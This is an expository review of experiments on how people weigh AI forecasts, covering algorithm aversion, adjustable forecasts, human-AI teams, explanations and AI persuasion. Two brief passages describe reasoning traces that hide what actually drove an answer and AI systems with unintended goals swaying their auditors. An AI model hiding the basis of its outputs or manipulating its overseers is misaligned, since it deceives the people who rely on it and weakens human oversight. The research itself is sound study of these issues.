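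The game also tested whether players would make an effort to get advice. In ten rounds, they could see the personal AI's forecast only if they typed a code within a few seconds. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Some of the decline came from failed attempts, but 20 of the 69 players never obtained the advice in any of the ten rounds. An official who never opens a forecasting system gives its forecasts no weight, whatever she thinks of machines, but most experiments miss this kind of non-use because they show the advice to every participant.

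### Advice that confirms and advice that contradicts

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid), published in July 2026, examined in more detail how people's starting beliefs affect their response to advice. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the hidden workings that produce the advice.) In the experiment, 377 Americans each looked at 160 photographs of faces and stated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw whether an "AI Assistant" rated the person as more likely over or under 21, and could revise their answer. The payment rule rewarded honest probabilities.

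The assistant gave a verdict without a number, so the researchers could not compute the usual measure, weight of advice, and instead measured how many percentage points participants changed their answers by. In 78.6% of the 60,252 cases, participants did not change their answer. The table shows the average response to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. The starting values of 45% and 55% are the midpoints of the ranges the researchers used.

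| First belief that the person is over 21 | Assistant's verdict | Average final belief | Belief implied by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 31.8% | 7% |
| about 45% | Over 21 | about 53% | 69% |
| about 55% | Under 21 | about 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 77.6% | 91% |

The last column follows from the assistant's record. The assistant announced "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who were not. That announcement was therefore 2.75 times as likely for someone over 21, so it should multiply the odds that the person is over 21 by 2.75. An announcement of "under 21" should divide those odds by 4. This calculation accepts people's first beliefs as stated and assumes that the assistant's mistakes were unrelated to theirs.

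By that standard, unsure people moved too little and nearly certain people moved too much. The error among the nearly certain may be smaller than it looks. Participants' first answers were on the right side of 50% only about 62% of the time, so many of those who claimed near-certainty were probably overconfident. When contradicted, they had good reason to doubt their own judgement as well as to reconsider the face.

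Advice that agreed with people had almost no effect. When participants were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 and the assistant agreed, their confidence moved by less than one point on average. This is reasonable because people who are nearly certain have little room to move. But the researchers estimated that average movement was already close to zero for people who started above 62%. Under the table's assumptions, a person who starts at 70% and hears "over 21" should go up to about 87%.

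Kovach and colleagues found that a simple rule described the averages better than the variants of Bayes' rule they tested. Under the simple rule, people treat "more likely over 21" as a claim that the probability is at least 50%. Those who already agree keep their estimate, while the rest move part of the way to 50% (56% of the way in the best-fitting version). An official who follows this rule and thinks a border closure is 70% likely will keep that estimate when a system forecasts that the closure is "likely", even if the forecast is based on evidence she has never seen. A forecast of 90% might lead her to revise her estimate, since it visibly differs from 70%, but the experiment did not test numerical advice.

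The researchers told half the participants how accurate the assistant was, including its separate accuracy rates for people over and under 21, but this made little difference to how they used it. Across both groups, participants' accuracy rose from 61.8% before the advice to 66.2% after it, while the assistant alone was right 76.3% of the time. Participants therefore gave the advice less weight than its accuracy warranted, which is algorithm aversion in one of its two senses. The experiment had no human adviser, so it is unknown whether they would have discounted a person's advice in the same way. People also practise guessing ages from photographs daily and may feel they do it well.

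### What the pooled studies found

Two large reviews published in 2025 combined many experiments comparing people's reactions to machines and humans. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer an AI system to a human only if they think that it is more capable at the task and that the task does not require personalisation, meaning attention to what makes an individual's case unique. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as a task that meets both conditions, and therapy and job interviews as tasks where people want someone to recognise their particular circumstances.

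People preferred AI where both conditions held (*d* = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) and preferred humans where either failed (*d* = −0.50, −0.63 to −0.37). The statistic *d* is the average response to AI minus the average response to a human, divided by the standard deviation of the responses. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, a *d* of −0.50 means that the average rating is three quarters of a point lower for AI than for the human. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference. A *d* of −0.50 is therefore a clear preference, but many people do not share it.

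Across the studies, appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, for attitudes than for behaviour, in countries with low unemployment, and in experiments where each person judged only the AI or only the human. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence about causes because countries differ in many other ways.

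The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* divides the studies into four groups. The figures below exclude eight outliers. The prediction interval is the range that should contain the true effect in about four out of five new samples of the same type.

| AI's perceived capability | Need for personalisation | Average *d* | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
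| High | High | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| Low | High | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| Low | Low | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Of the 300 results in the three negative groups, 273 concern tasks for which the perceived capability of AI was low. People who prefer a human for a task that humans do better are choosing the right adviser. Most of the evidence for "AI aversion" in this review therefore does not show people rejecting a machine they believe to be superior. The 27 results with high perceived capability and a high need for personalisation come closest to showing this.

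The perceptions are also second-hand, because a group of coders rated how capable AI seemed in each situation and how much personalisation the situation required, according to MIT Sloan. The participants in the original experiments may have seen things differently, particularly in older studies. The supplement lists no article later than 2022, so the review provides little evidence about reactions to current language models.

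The coders also rated how much logical reasoning each task involved. People did not reliably prefer AI for the more analytical tasks, even when those tasks required little personalisation (*d* = −0.20). Analytical tasks are not quite the same as objective ones, but this result is a reason for caution about the idea that people will accept a machine's forecast once they see forecasting as a matter of facts and figures. They may also need to believe that the machine forecasts better than a person does.

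Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found a smaller average aversion. They combined 287 results covering 119,358 people and found an overall effect of *d* = −0.15 (−0.22 to −0.08). If ratings are normally distributed, an effect of this size means that a randomly chosen rating of the human is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 54% of the time. The review appeared in a marketing journal, and 170 of its results concern consumers. The other 117 concern professional settings such as courts, where acceptance was about the same as among consumers after adjustment for other differences.

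Acceptance rose by about 0.02 for each year of publication. If that rate held, the average aversion would disappear in seven or eight years. But the experiments differed from year to year, so the trend could partly reflect changes in what researchers chose to study. The middle half of the results ranged from about −0.43 to 0.26, so researchers found substantial preferences in both directions.

The same analysis identified conditions that would favour a government forecasting system. People accepted AI more when they believed it was more capable than humans (a difference of 0.48), when it only gave advice instead of acting by itself (0.34), and when they could earn extra rewards for performing well (0.36). The last condition seldom applies to officials, because few offices reward accurate forecasts.

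### Attitudes and behaviour

People's ratings of trust are a poor guide to how they will use a forecast. Some people in the 2015 studies bet against a model they trusted more than themselves. In the review by Li and colleagues, the average effects for attitudes and behaviour were similar (−0.12 and −0.17), but when the analysis adjusted for other differences between studies, acceptance was 0.27 lower for behaviour than for attitudes. Qin and colleagues also found more appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour, so people may speak more favourably about AI than they act.

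Even the behavioural results are limited evidence of how officials act at work. Li and colleagues counted intentions to use AI as behaviour, along with actual use, and only 7 of their 287 results came from real-world settings. Deciding to use a system is also different from deciding how far to follow it. Two officials could both say they would consult a forecasting system and rate it 5 out of 7, and one could then move their own estimates a tenth of the way towards its forecasts while the other copied them. No attitude scale would distinguish the two officials or show which of them was closer to calibrated reliance.

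### Which result applies to public events

Forecasts of elections, outbreaks and oil prices do not normally need to take account of what makes a person unique, which is what Qin and colleagues mean by personalisation. The expected reaction then depends on whether people think the machine is more capable. It is 0.27 if perceived capability is high and −0.47 if it is low. MIT Sloan (2025) says people readily choose AI over human experts for stock trends, so similar numerical series probably belong in the high-capability group.

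Political crises are harder to classify. An official may think that a coup or a border closure depends on personalities and private conversations that no machine can account for. She may also feel that her crisis is unique, much as patients feel that a machine will miss what is special about them. None of the pooled studies establishes that people feel this way about countries as well as themselves, but if they do, officials could resist even a machine with a good record.

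The pooled averages are therefore a weak basis for predicting how a given office will react. Even in the favourable group, the prediction interval runs from mild aversion to strong appreciation. Reactions to language models are harder still to predict, because most label experiments hold the content of the advice constant, while a real language model also writes different advice from a human colleague. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the language model had no label and at first no track record, yet it persuaded far more people than the human advisers did.

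## Experiments that let people adjust the forecast

In the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people had to choose between a model's forecasts and a human's, and could not combine them. Officials can usually change a machine's figure before passing it on, just as many courts and welfare agencies let staff override risk scores. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether this freedom makes people more willing to use a model they know to be imperfect.

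### Three studies of limited adjustment

In all three studies, participants forecast the percentiles of real high school students on a standardised maths test. They saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used. The researchers told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid a bonus for accuracy.

In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory each made 20 forecasts. One group had to choose between using their own forecasts and using the model's unchanged. Two other groups could make limited changes to the model's forecasts if they chose to use the model. Study 2 had 816 online participants and varied how much they could change the model's forecasts.

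| Study | Changes allowed to people who chose the model | Share choosing the model | Average change they made (percentiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 32% | – |
| 1 | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.29 |
| 1 | Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% | 4.71 |
| 2 | None | 47% | – |
| 2 | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |
| 2 | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 2 | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |

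Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could move each forecast by only 2 percentiles as when they could move it by 10. If participants had mainly wanted to correct the model's mistakes, far fewer should have chosen it under the tighter limit, since a 2-percentile change does little to fix an average error of 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people want some control over the forecast but care little how much. However, with about 208 people in each group, the 3-percentage-point gap between the widest and narrowest limits has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the size of the limit could still matter somewhat. The researchers did not test limits below 2 or above 10.

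In an earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who could change ten forecasts changed 8.54 on average, and only 39% used all ten changes.

The size of the limit affected how people used the model more than whether they chose it. In Study 2, more people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles than when they could not adjust them at all. But they then moved away from the model's forecasts, so the group's forecasts were, on average, not significantly closer to the model's than those of the group with no allowance. The forecasts of the two groups with tighter limits were significantly closer. All three groups that could adjust the model made smaller errors than the group that could not, mainly because fewer people relied entirely on their own forecasts, which were sometimes very inaccurate.

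A fourth group in Study 1 saw every model forecast and could use it as they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.18 percentiles on average. In the group that could not change the model's forecasts, everyone made their own without seeing the model's, and these differed from the model's by 18.66 percentiles. Seeing the model's forecast first therefore seems to have pulled people towards it, even when they were free to ignore it.

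### After the model has made mistakes

Study 3 tested whether people would stay with an adjustable model after learning how it had performed. The researchers randomly assigned 818 people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles or adjust them freely. After ten forecasts, participants learned their average error and chose a method for ten more.

More than 80% of each group chose to use the model in some form, most often with adjustments. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had used the fixed model. The people who had made adjustments may have learned that their changes did not help much. But those who had used the fixed model had made no forecasts of their own, so they had seen no evidence of how badly they would do.

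In the second round, the average errors were 17.90 percentiles for people who made limited changes, 18.20 for those who used the model alone, 20.25 for those who changed it freely and 24.50 for those who used only their own forecasts. People had chosen these methods, so differences in skill or effort could have affected the comparison. But comparisons between randomly assigned groups also support limiting adjustments. People whose options included limited adjustment made smaller errors in the second round than people whose options included free adjustment instead. In the first round, free adjustment was significantly less accurate than the fixed model, but limited adjustment was not significantly less accurate.

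The formula for combining forecasts gives an estimate of how much adjustment was worth making. It can be applied by assuming that people's own forecasts typically miss by 24.5 percentiles, that the model's miss by 18.2, and that the two differ by 18.7. If the errors are also unbiased and follow bell curves, their correlation is about 0.65 and the best weight for the model's forecast is about 0.89. The best adjustments would then change the model's forecast by about 2 percentiles on average and reduce its error by only 0.1 percentiles. The estimate is crude because these figures come from different samples, but it suggests why limited adjustment by participants, who had no information that the model lacked, made so little difference to accuracy.

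### Comparison with other remedies

In a further experiment with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants an algorithm's forecasts and others an earlier participant's forecasts. Letting participants change the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the human from 21% to 41%. Because the two increases were about the same, the freedom to adjust does not seem to work by removing a specific distrust of machines.

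Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23. Changing the environment in which people used the algorithm had a larger effect (0.55) than changing the algorithm or the person. The remedies the researchers considered most promising included telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and describing the task as more objective.

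These headline figures do not rank freedom to adjust separately. On the same scale, a standard conversion gives about 1.05 for the increase from 32% to 76% in Study 1 and about 0.53 for the increase from 47% to 70% in Study 2. Both are well above the average for all remedies, but they come from the team that proposed this remedy, and they count people as using the model even if they then change every forecast. None of these effects measures an improvement in accuracy, because a remedy can increase the use of a bad algorithm as easily as a good one.

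### When wider use is worth a worse forecast

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts can make those forecasts slightly worse and still make an office more accurate overall, if enough people would otherwise ignore the model. Suppose people's own forecasts miss by 24 percentiles on average, the model's by 18 and the adjusted ones by 19. Each person who switches from their own forecasts to the fixed model then reduces their average error by 6 percentiles, and each person who switches to the adjustable model reduces it by 5.

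At the rates of use in Study 2, 47% for the fixed model and 70% for the adjustable one, allowing adjustment reduces the average error across everyone from 21.2 to 20.5. But if 90% of an office already uses the fixed model and adjustment would raise this to 95%, the average error rises from 18.6 to 19.25. With these numbers, use has to increase by a fifth to make up for the adjustable model's less accurate forecasts, which is impossible once more than five in six people use the fixed model.

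The result also depends on how badly people adjust the forecasts. If the adjusted forecasts missed by 20.25, as they did for people who changed them freely in the second round of Study 3, an increase in use from 47% to 70% would slightly raise the average error, from 21.2 to 21.4. A limit on adjustments can therefore improve accuracy even if it doesn't affect how many people choose the model.

An office could avoid the trade-off by requiring everyone to use the model unchanged, which would lower the average error to 18 in this example. People in Study 3 who had to do this were less satisfied with the method than those who could adjust the forecasts, and employees might push to have the rule removed. The rule would also be a mistake if employees had important information that the model did not use.

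### Managers' changes to demand forecasts

For decades, companies have let people adjust statistical forecasts, and their records show what happens when those people have information of their own. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied more than 60,000 demand forecasts at four British-based companies: a retailer and manufacturers of food, medicines and cleaning products. Software produced the first forecasts, and staff then adjusted some of them to account for things like sales promotions.

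Fildes and Goodwin put the average share of forecasts adjusted at 75%, which seems to leave out the retailer. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) gives figures of 61% to 92% for the manufacturers, but 8% and 14% for the retailer's two product groups. Because the retailer made most of the forecasts, the share for the whole data set was 19%. Its four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to make every week and could not have reviewed them all. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

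At the three manufacturers, adjustments reduced the average error, measured as a percentage of actual sales, by 3.6 percentage points. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that managers make large changes only when they have good information, because a large change that proved wrong could embarrass them. Many of the small changes looked like attempts by managers to show that they were doing their job.

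Downward changes helped much more often than upward ones. In more than a third of the manufacturers' upward changes, staff raised a forecast that was already too high. If the companies had allowed only downward changes, the improvement would have been more than 20 points instead of 3.6. The measure exaggerates this difference somewhat, because a forecast that is too high can miss by several hundred per cent of actual sales, while one that is too low cannot miss by more than 100 per cent. But that does not explain why staff so often raised forecasts that were already too high. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing.

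An official's equivalent of an upward change is a change towards what she or her colleagues would like to be true. An embassy that has spent years improving relations with a neighbour may want to lower the forecast probability that the border will close, while a unit seeking a bigger budget may want to raise it. The company data are a reason to check for both, but they cannot show which is more common in government.

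The retailer's staff were often estimating how much stock would be enough in all but extreme cases, rather than the most likely sales, and calling the result a forecast. Their upward changes therefore looked like very poor forecasts, increasing the average error from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting first and allowing for the consequences of error afterwards. An official who raises a 10% risk to 30% because a closure would be disastrous makes the same mistake as the retailer's staff. Anyone who later reads the 30% as a probability will be misled, and the office can no longer tell from its record whether the machine or the official forecasts better.

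Later evidence is less favourable to managers' inside knowledge. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustment typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. They found weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and forecasters seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. Statistically correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias improved them. An office could apply such a correction and still let people adjust forecasts, although they might value that freedom less if they knew a formula would partly undo their changes.

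### Setting a limit

The laboratory and company results support different limits on adjustments. In the laboratory, tight limits kept people close to a model that they could hardly improve on. In the companies, small adjustments were mostly a waste of time, and the large ones that a tight limit would block were the most useful. The most likely reason is that managers can know about a cancelled order or a coming promotion, while the people making forecasts about students had no information that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits may not improve accuracy when people have important extra information.

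One compromise would be to let people make small changes freely, to get them to use the system, and to require a written reason for large ones. Fildes and Goodwin want a recorded reason for every change. In their survey, 69% of companies claimed to keep such records, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

The student-ranking experiments did not test limits on how far people can adjust a probability. An official allowed to adjust forecasts by up to 2 percentage points can barely change a forecast of 40%, but she can turn a 2% warning into 0%. Limiting the change in the odds instead avoids this. If she may multiply or divide the odds by no more than 1.5, she can move a 40% forecast to anywhere between about 31% and 50%, and a 2% forecast to between about 1.3% and 3%.

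### Combinations of people and AI

Whether human adjustment improves a forecast depends heavily on which is more accurate to begin with, the person or the machine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, a version of *d* corrected for small samples.

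| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
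| The same, where the human was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but when the AI was more accurate than they were, people with AI did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with AI 90%. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

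The comparison with "the better of the two" is demanding, since an office deciding in advance doesn't know which will do better. When people and AI are about equally good, the higher of their two measured scores will also partly reflect luck, which makes the combination look worse than it is. This effect can't explain a result as large as the −0.54, but it could contribute to the overall average.

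Most officials are probably in the position of the people judging hotel reviews when they face questions like those in the forecasting contests, where the best systems roughly match professional forecasters. They may be in the position of the bird-watchers when they have reliable private information about a question. The same official could be in both positions in one morning, so a general rule that allows or forbids adjusting forecasts will sometimes be wrong.

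The pattern has persisted with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Humans working with AI beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two, human or AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The shortfall is based on only 171 results, because most experiments did not measure the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 when outlying experiments are excluded. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers made only small checks. An agent from a different model family agreed with 83% of the full-text decisions about which papers to include.

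One reason for the poor results may be that participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that participants were told the correct answers as they went along in only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 review. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, combinations scored 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. The evidence is tentative, because neither figure is clearly different from zero and no experiment randomly varied the feedback. Officials, too, rarely get feedback this promptly.

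The same paper notes that statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgements often beat both. If an official recorded her own probability before seeing the machine's, her office could combine the two without relying on her to decide how far to adjust hers. But she would lose control over the final figure, and participants in the student-ranking experiments seemed to value that control. None of them had the chance to choose a statistical combination.

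Officials and the system could also divide the work. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the studies differed in other ways that could explain this. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, with an average gain of 0.22 that could easily have been chance. In forecasting, an official might supply a fact that the system lacks, such as a report that border guards have cancelled all leave, and let the system recalculate the probability. She would still influence the forecast, without having to guess how many points her information is worth. If the system belongs to an outside company, secrecy rules could stop her from sharing the fact, and she would have to make the adjustment herself.

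## Experiments on explanations and written rationales

An official deciding whether to adjust a machine's forecast will usually look at the reasons that come with it. Those reasons can have three effects, each of which can occur without the others. They can raise her trust so that she follows the system more often, make her final judgements more accurate, or help her discriminate, which means following good forecasts more often than bad ones.

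Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. Without explanations, officials accept 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, so 64% of their final answers are right. If explanations raise both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points, officials trust the system more and their accuracy rises to 68%, but they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They gain only because the system is usually right. If it were right 30% of the time, the same explanations would reduce their accuracy from 56% to 52%.

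### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Before chatbots became common, Bansal, Wu and colleagues measured these effects separately in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases in the review.

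On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer reached 88%. Explanations made people agree more with the AI whether it was right or wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. On book reviews, however, explanations improved people's performance when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious.

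Language models usually explain their answers in fluent prose without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional language model, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, three clickable sources or both. The last column of the table averages the results for right and wrong answers.

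| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with right answers more than with wrong ones, so they may have slightly helped people tell the two apart, but the researchers did not report that difference as significant. Without sources, participants rated wrong answers with explanations as well justified as the right ones (5.51 and 5.52 on a seven-point scale). Explanations also made people less likely to ask a follow-up question. For wrong answers without sources, the share likely to ask one fell from 65% to 28%.

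*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to forecasting. Its 320 participants predicted whether a pupil would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and some also saw an explanation written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the model, but no style measurably changed people's accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because reliance rose at least as much when the model was wrong as when it was right. The extremely persuasive style did not increase reliance further, possibly because its exaggerated language put people off.

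*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much better result. People answered LSAT questions with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the model's prediction were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for those who also read a language model's explanation. The explanations helped people accept the model's right answers and recover from its wrong ones. The published test statistics imply only about 80 participants in four groups, but a gain of 24 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

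One likely reason for the gain is that an LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check the argument line by line. Bansal and colleagues found no benefit on LSAT questions, but their explanations were at most two sentences long. An official reading about a possible border closure can check whether the reasoning is coherent, but often can't tell whether it is right about the president's intentions. Explanations will probably help her less than they helped people answering LSAT questions.

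### What a machine's rationale contains

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reproduces a forecast by FutureSearch's system. The question was how likely it was that respiratory infections such as the common cold would fall by half in the United States by 2040, given a new philanthropic project to end them. The system answered 7%, cited 212 sources and gave four reasons:

- More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of work on vaccines had failed.
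- The project's own plan put its products at least five to seven years away.
- People might not bother to use nasal sprays regularly against a mild illness, and air-cleaning equipment is expensive to install.
- The United States does not routinely count colds, so even a real fall might be hard to demonstrate.

Rationales like this usually combine sources, causal steps and a base rate (how often similar events have happened before). Here the failed vaccine research serves as a rough base rate, without a number. Developers often ask for these elements. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes instructions to start from a base rate, adjust it for the specific case, and argue for both a high and a low probability.

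The reasons given for a forecast can show a reader that it addresses a slightly different question from hers. The last of the four reasons concerns whether anyone could prove that infections had fallen, which matters little to a health ministry planning for fewer patients. The ministry should disregard that reason and use a somewhat higher probability, but it could not have known to do this from the 7% figure alone.

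However, the rationale does not explain why the answer is 7%. It describes a chain of requirements that must all be met but gives no probability for any of them. Four independent requirements would all be met 7% of the time if each had a 51% chance, less than 1% of the time at 30% each, and 13% of the time at 60% each, and the same text would fit any of these figures. Astral Codex Ten obtained two other forecasts that support the number better, 8.8% from Preseen's system and 5–10% from a human superforecaster, although all three forecasts could share the same mistaken assumptions.

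### Whether the reasons produced the number

Kim and colleagues distinguish an explanation of why an answer is correct from an account of how the model arrived at it. Readers find the two hard to tell apart. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it had generated before answering. Another saw a defence of the answer that a different model had written afterwards. Participants said the trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 56.5% of cases. They said the same of the defence in 83.0% of cases, although it was not a record of that process.

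A reasoning trace is not a dependable record of how a model reached its answer either. Palod and colleagues cite several studies in which the trace did not faithfully reflect what had determined the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. For a forecasting system, the hint might be a prediction-market price. The system could take its probability almost entirely from that price and then write several paragraphs about other evidence without mentioning the market.

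The way suppliers build their systems can further weaken the link between a forecast and its written rationale. When a system such as Cassi AI's combines several models' forecasts, one model's reasons may not explain the combined forecast. If the supplier then statistically corrects that forecast for poor calibration, it might change from 7% to 4% while the rationale stays the same.

An office could test a rationale by running the system several times with and without a supposedly decisive fact in its source material. If the forecast probability barely changes, the fact probably had little influence, unless other sources implied it. Without such a test, a government that must justify a decision publicly should present the rationale as an argument for the forecast and not as a record of how the system produced it.

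### Good reasons and good forecasts

Some features of people's rationales are associated with accuracy. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2022) analysed rationales from geopolitical forecasting tournaments and found that the top forecasters used comparison classes (groups of similar past events) more, referred more to the past and did more to reconcile conflicting considerations.

The same features could be a poor guide to a machine's accuracy. A person who looks up a base rate without being told to shows a good habit that probably helps with other questions too. But a system instructed to give a base rate and arguments on both sides will include them in its bad forecasts as well as its good ones. Readers therefore learn little from seeing a base rate, though they may still learn something from whether the comparison class is sensible.

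An office could have analysts grade old rationales from its own archive without knowing the outcomes, then test whether the grades predict the size of the forecast errors. Unless they do, a well-written rationale is no reason to give a forecast more weight than the system's record supports.

### Persuasion without accuracy

Language models can write convincing reasons for opposite conclusions. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions. The ratings shifted when people read a model's arguments for an answer, against it, or both.

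Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

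The human persuaders included world-champion debaters. These debaters helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control conversation, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Effect of humans (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
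| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

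The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants also seemed largely unable to spot falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up.

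These results may not carry over fully to forecasts, because the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade and measured opinions about policies rather than probabilities. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But that fading does little to protect an official who acts on a warning within days, and a long rationale with hundreds of sources contains the kind of material that persuaded people.

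Suppose an office receives 100 warnings a year, and 20 prove right. Without written rationales, officials act on 60% of those 20 and on 30% of the 80 false alarms. If persuasive rationales raise both rates by 20 percentage points, officials respond to four more real crises but also to 16 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if missing a crisis is more than four times as bad as responding to a false alarm.

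Even then, the officials have not made that choice deliberately. The writing has in effect lowered their action threshold, the probability above which acting on a warning costs less, on average, than not acting. Those costs should determine the threshold, but the size of the drop depends on how well the rationale is written. Equally persuasive reasons for a low probability could stop officials from preparing for a real crisis.

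Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI systems with goals their developers did not intend could sway the people who audit them. Officials therefore have particular reason to seek evidence from other sources when an AI system reassures them about the risks of AI.

### Stated uncertainty and disclosure of AI authorship

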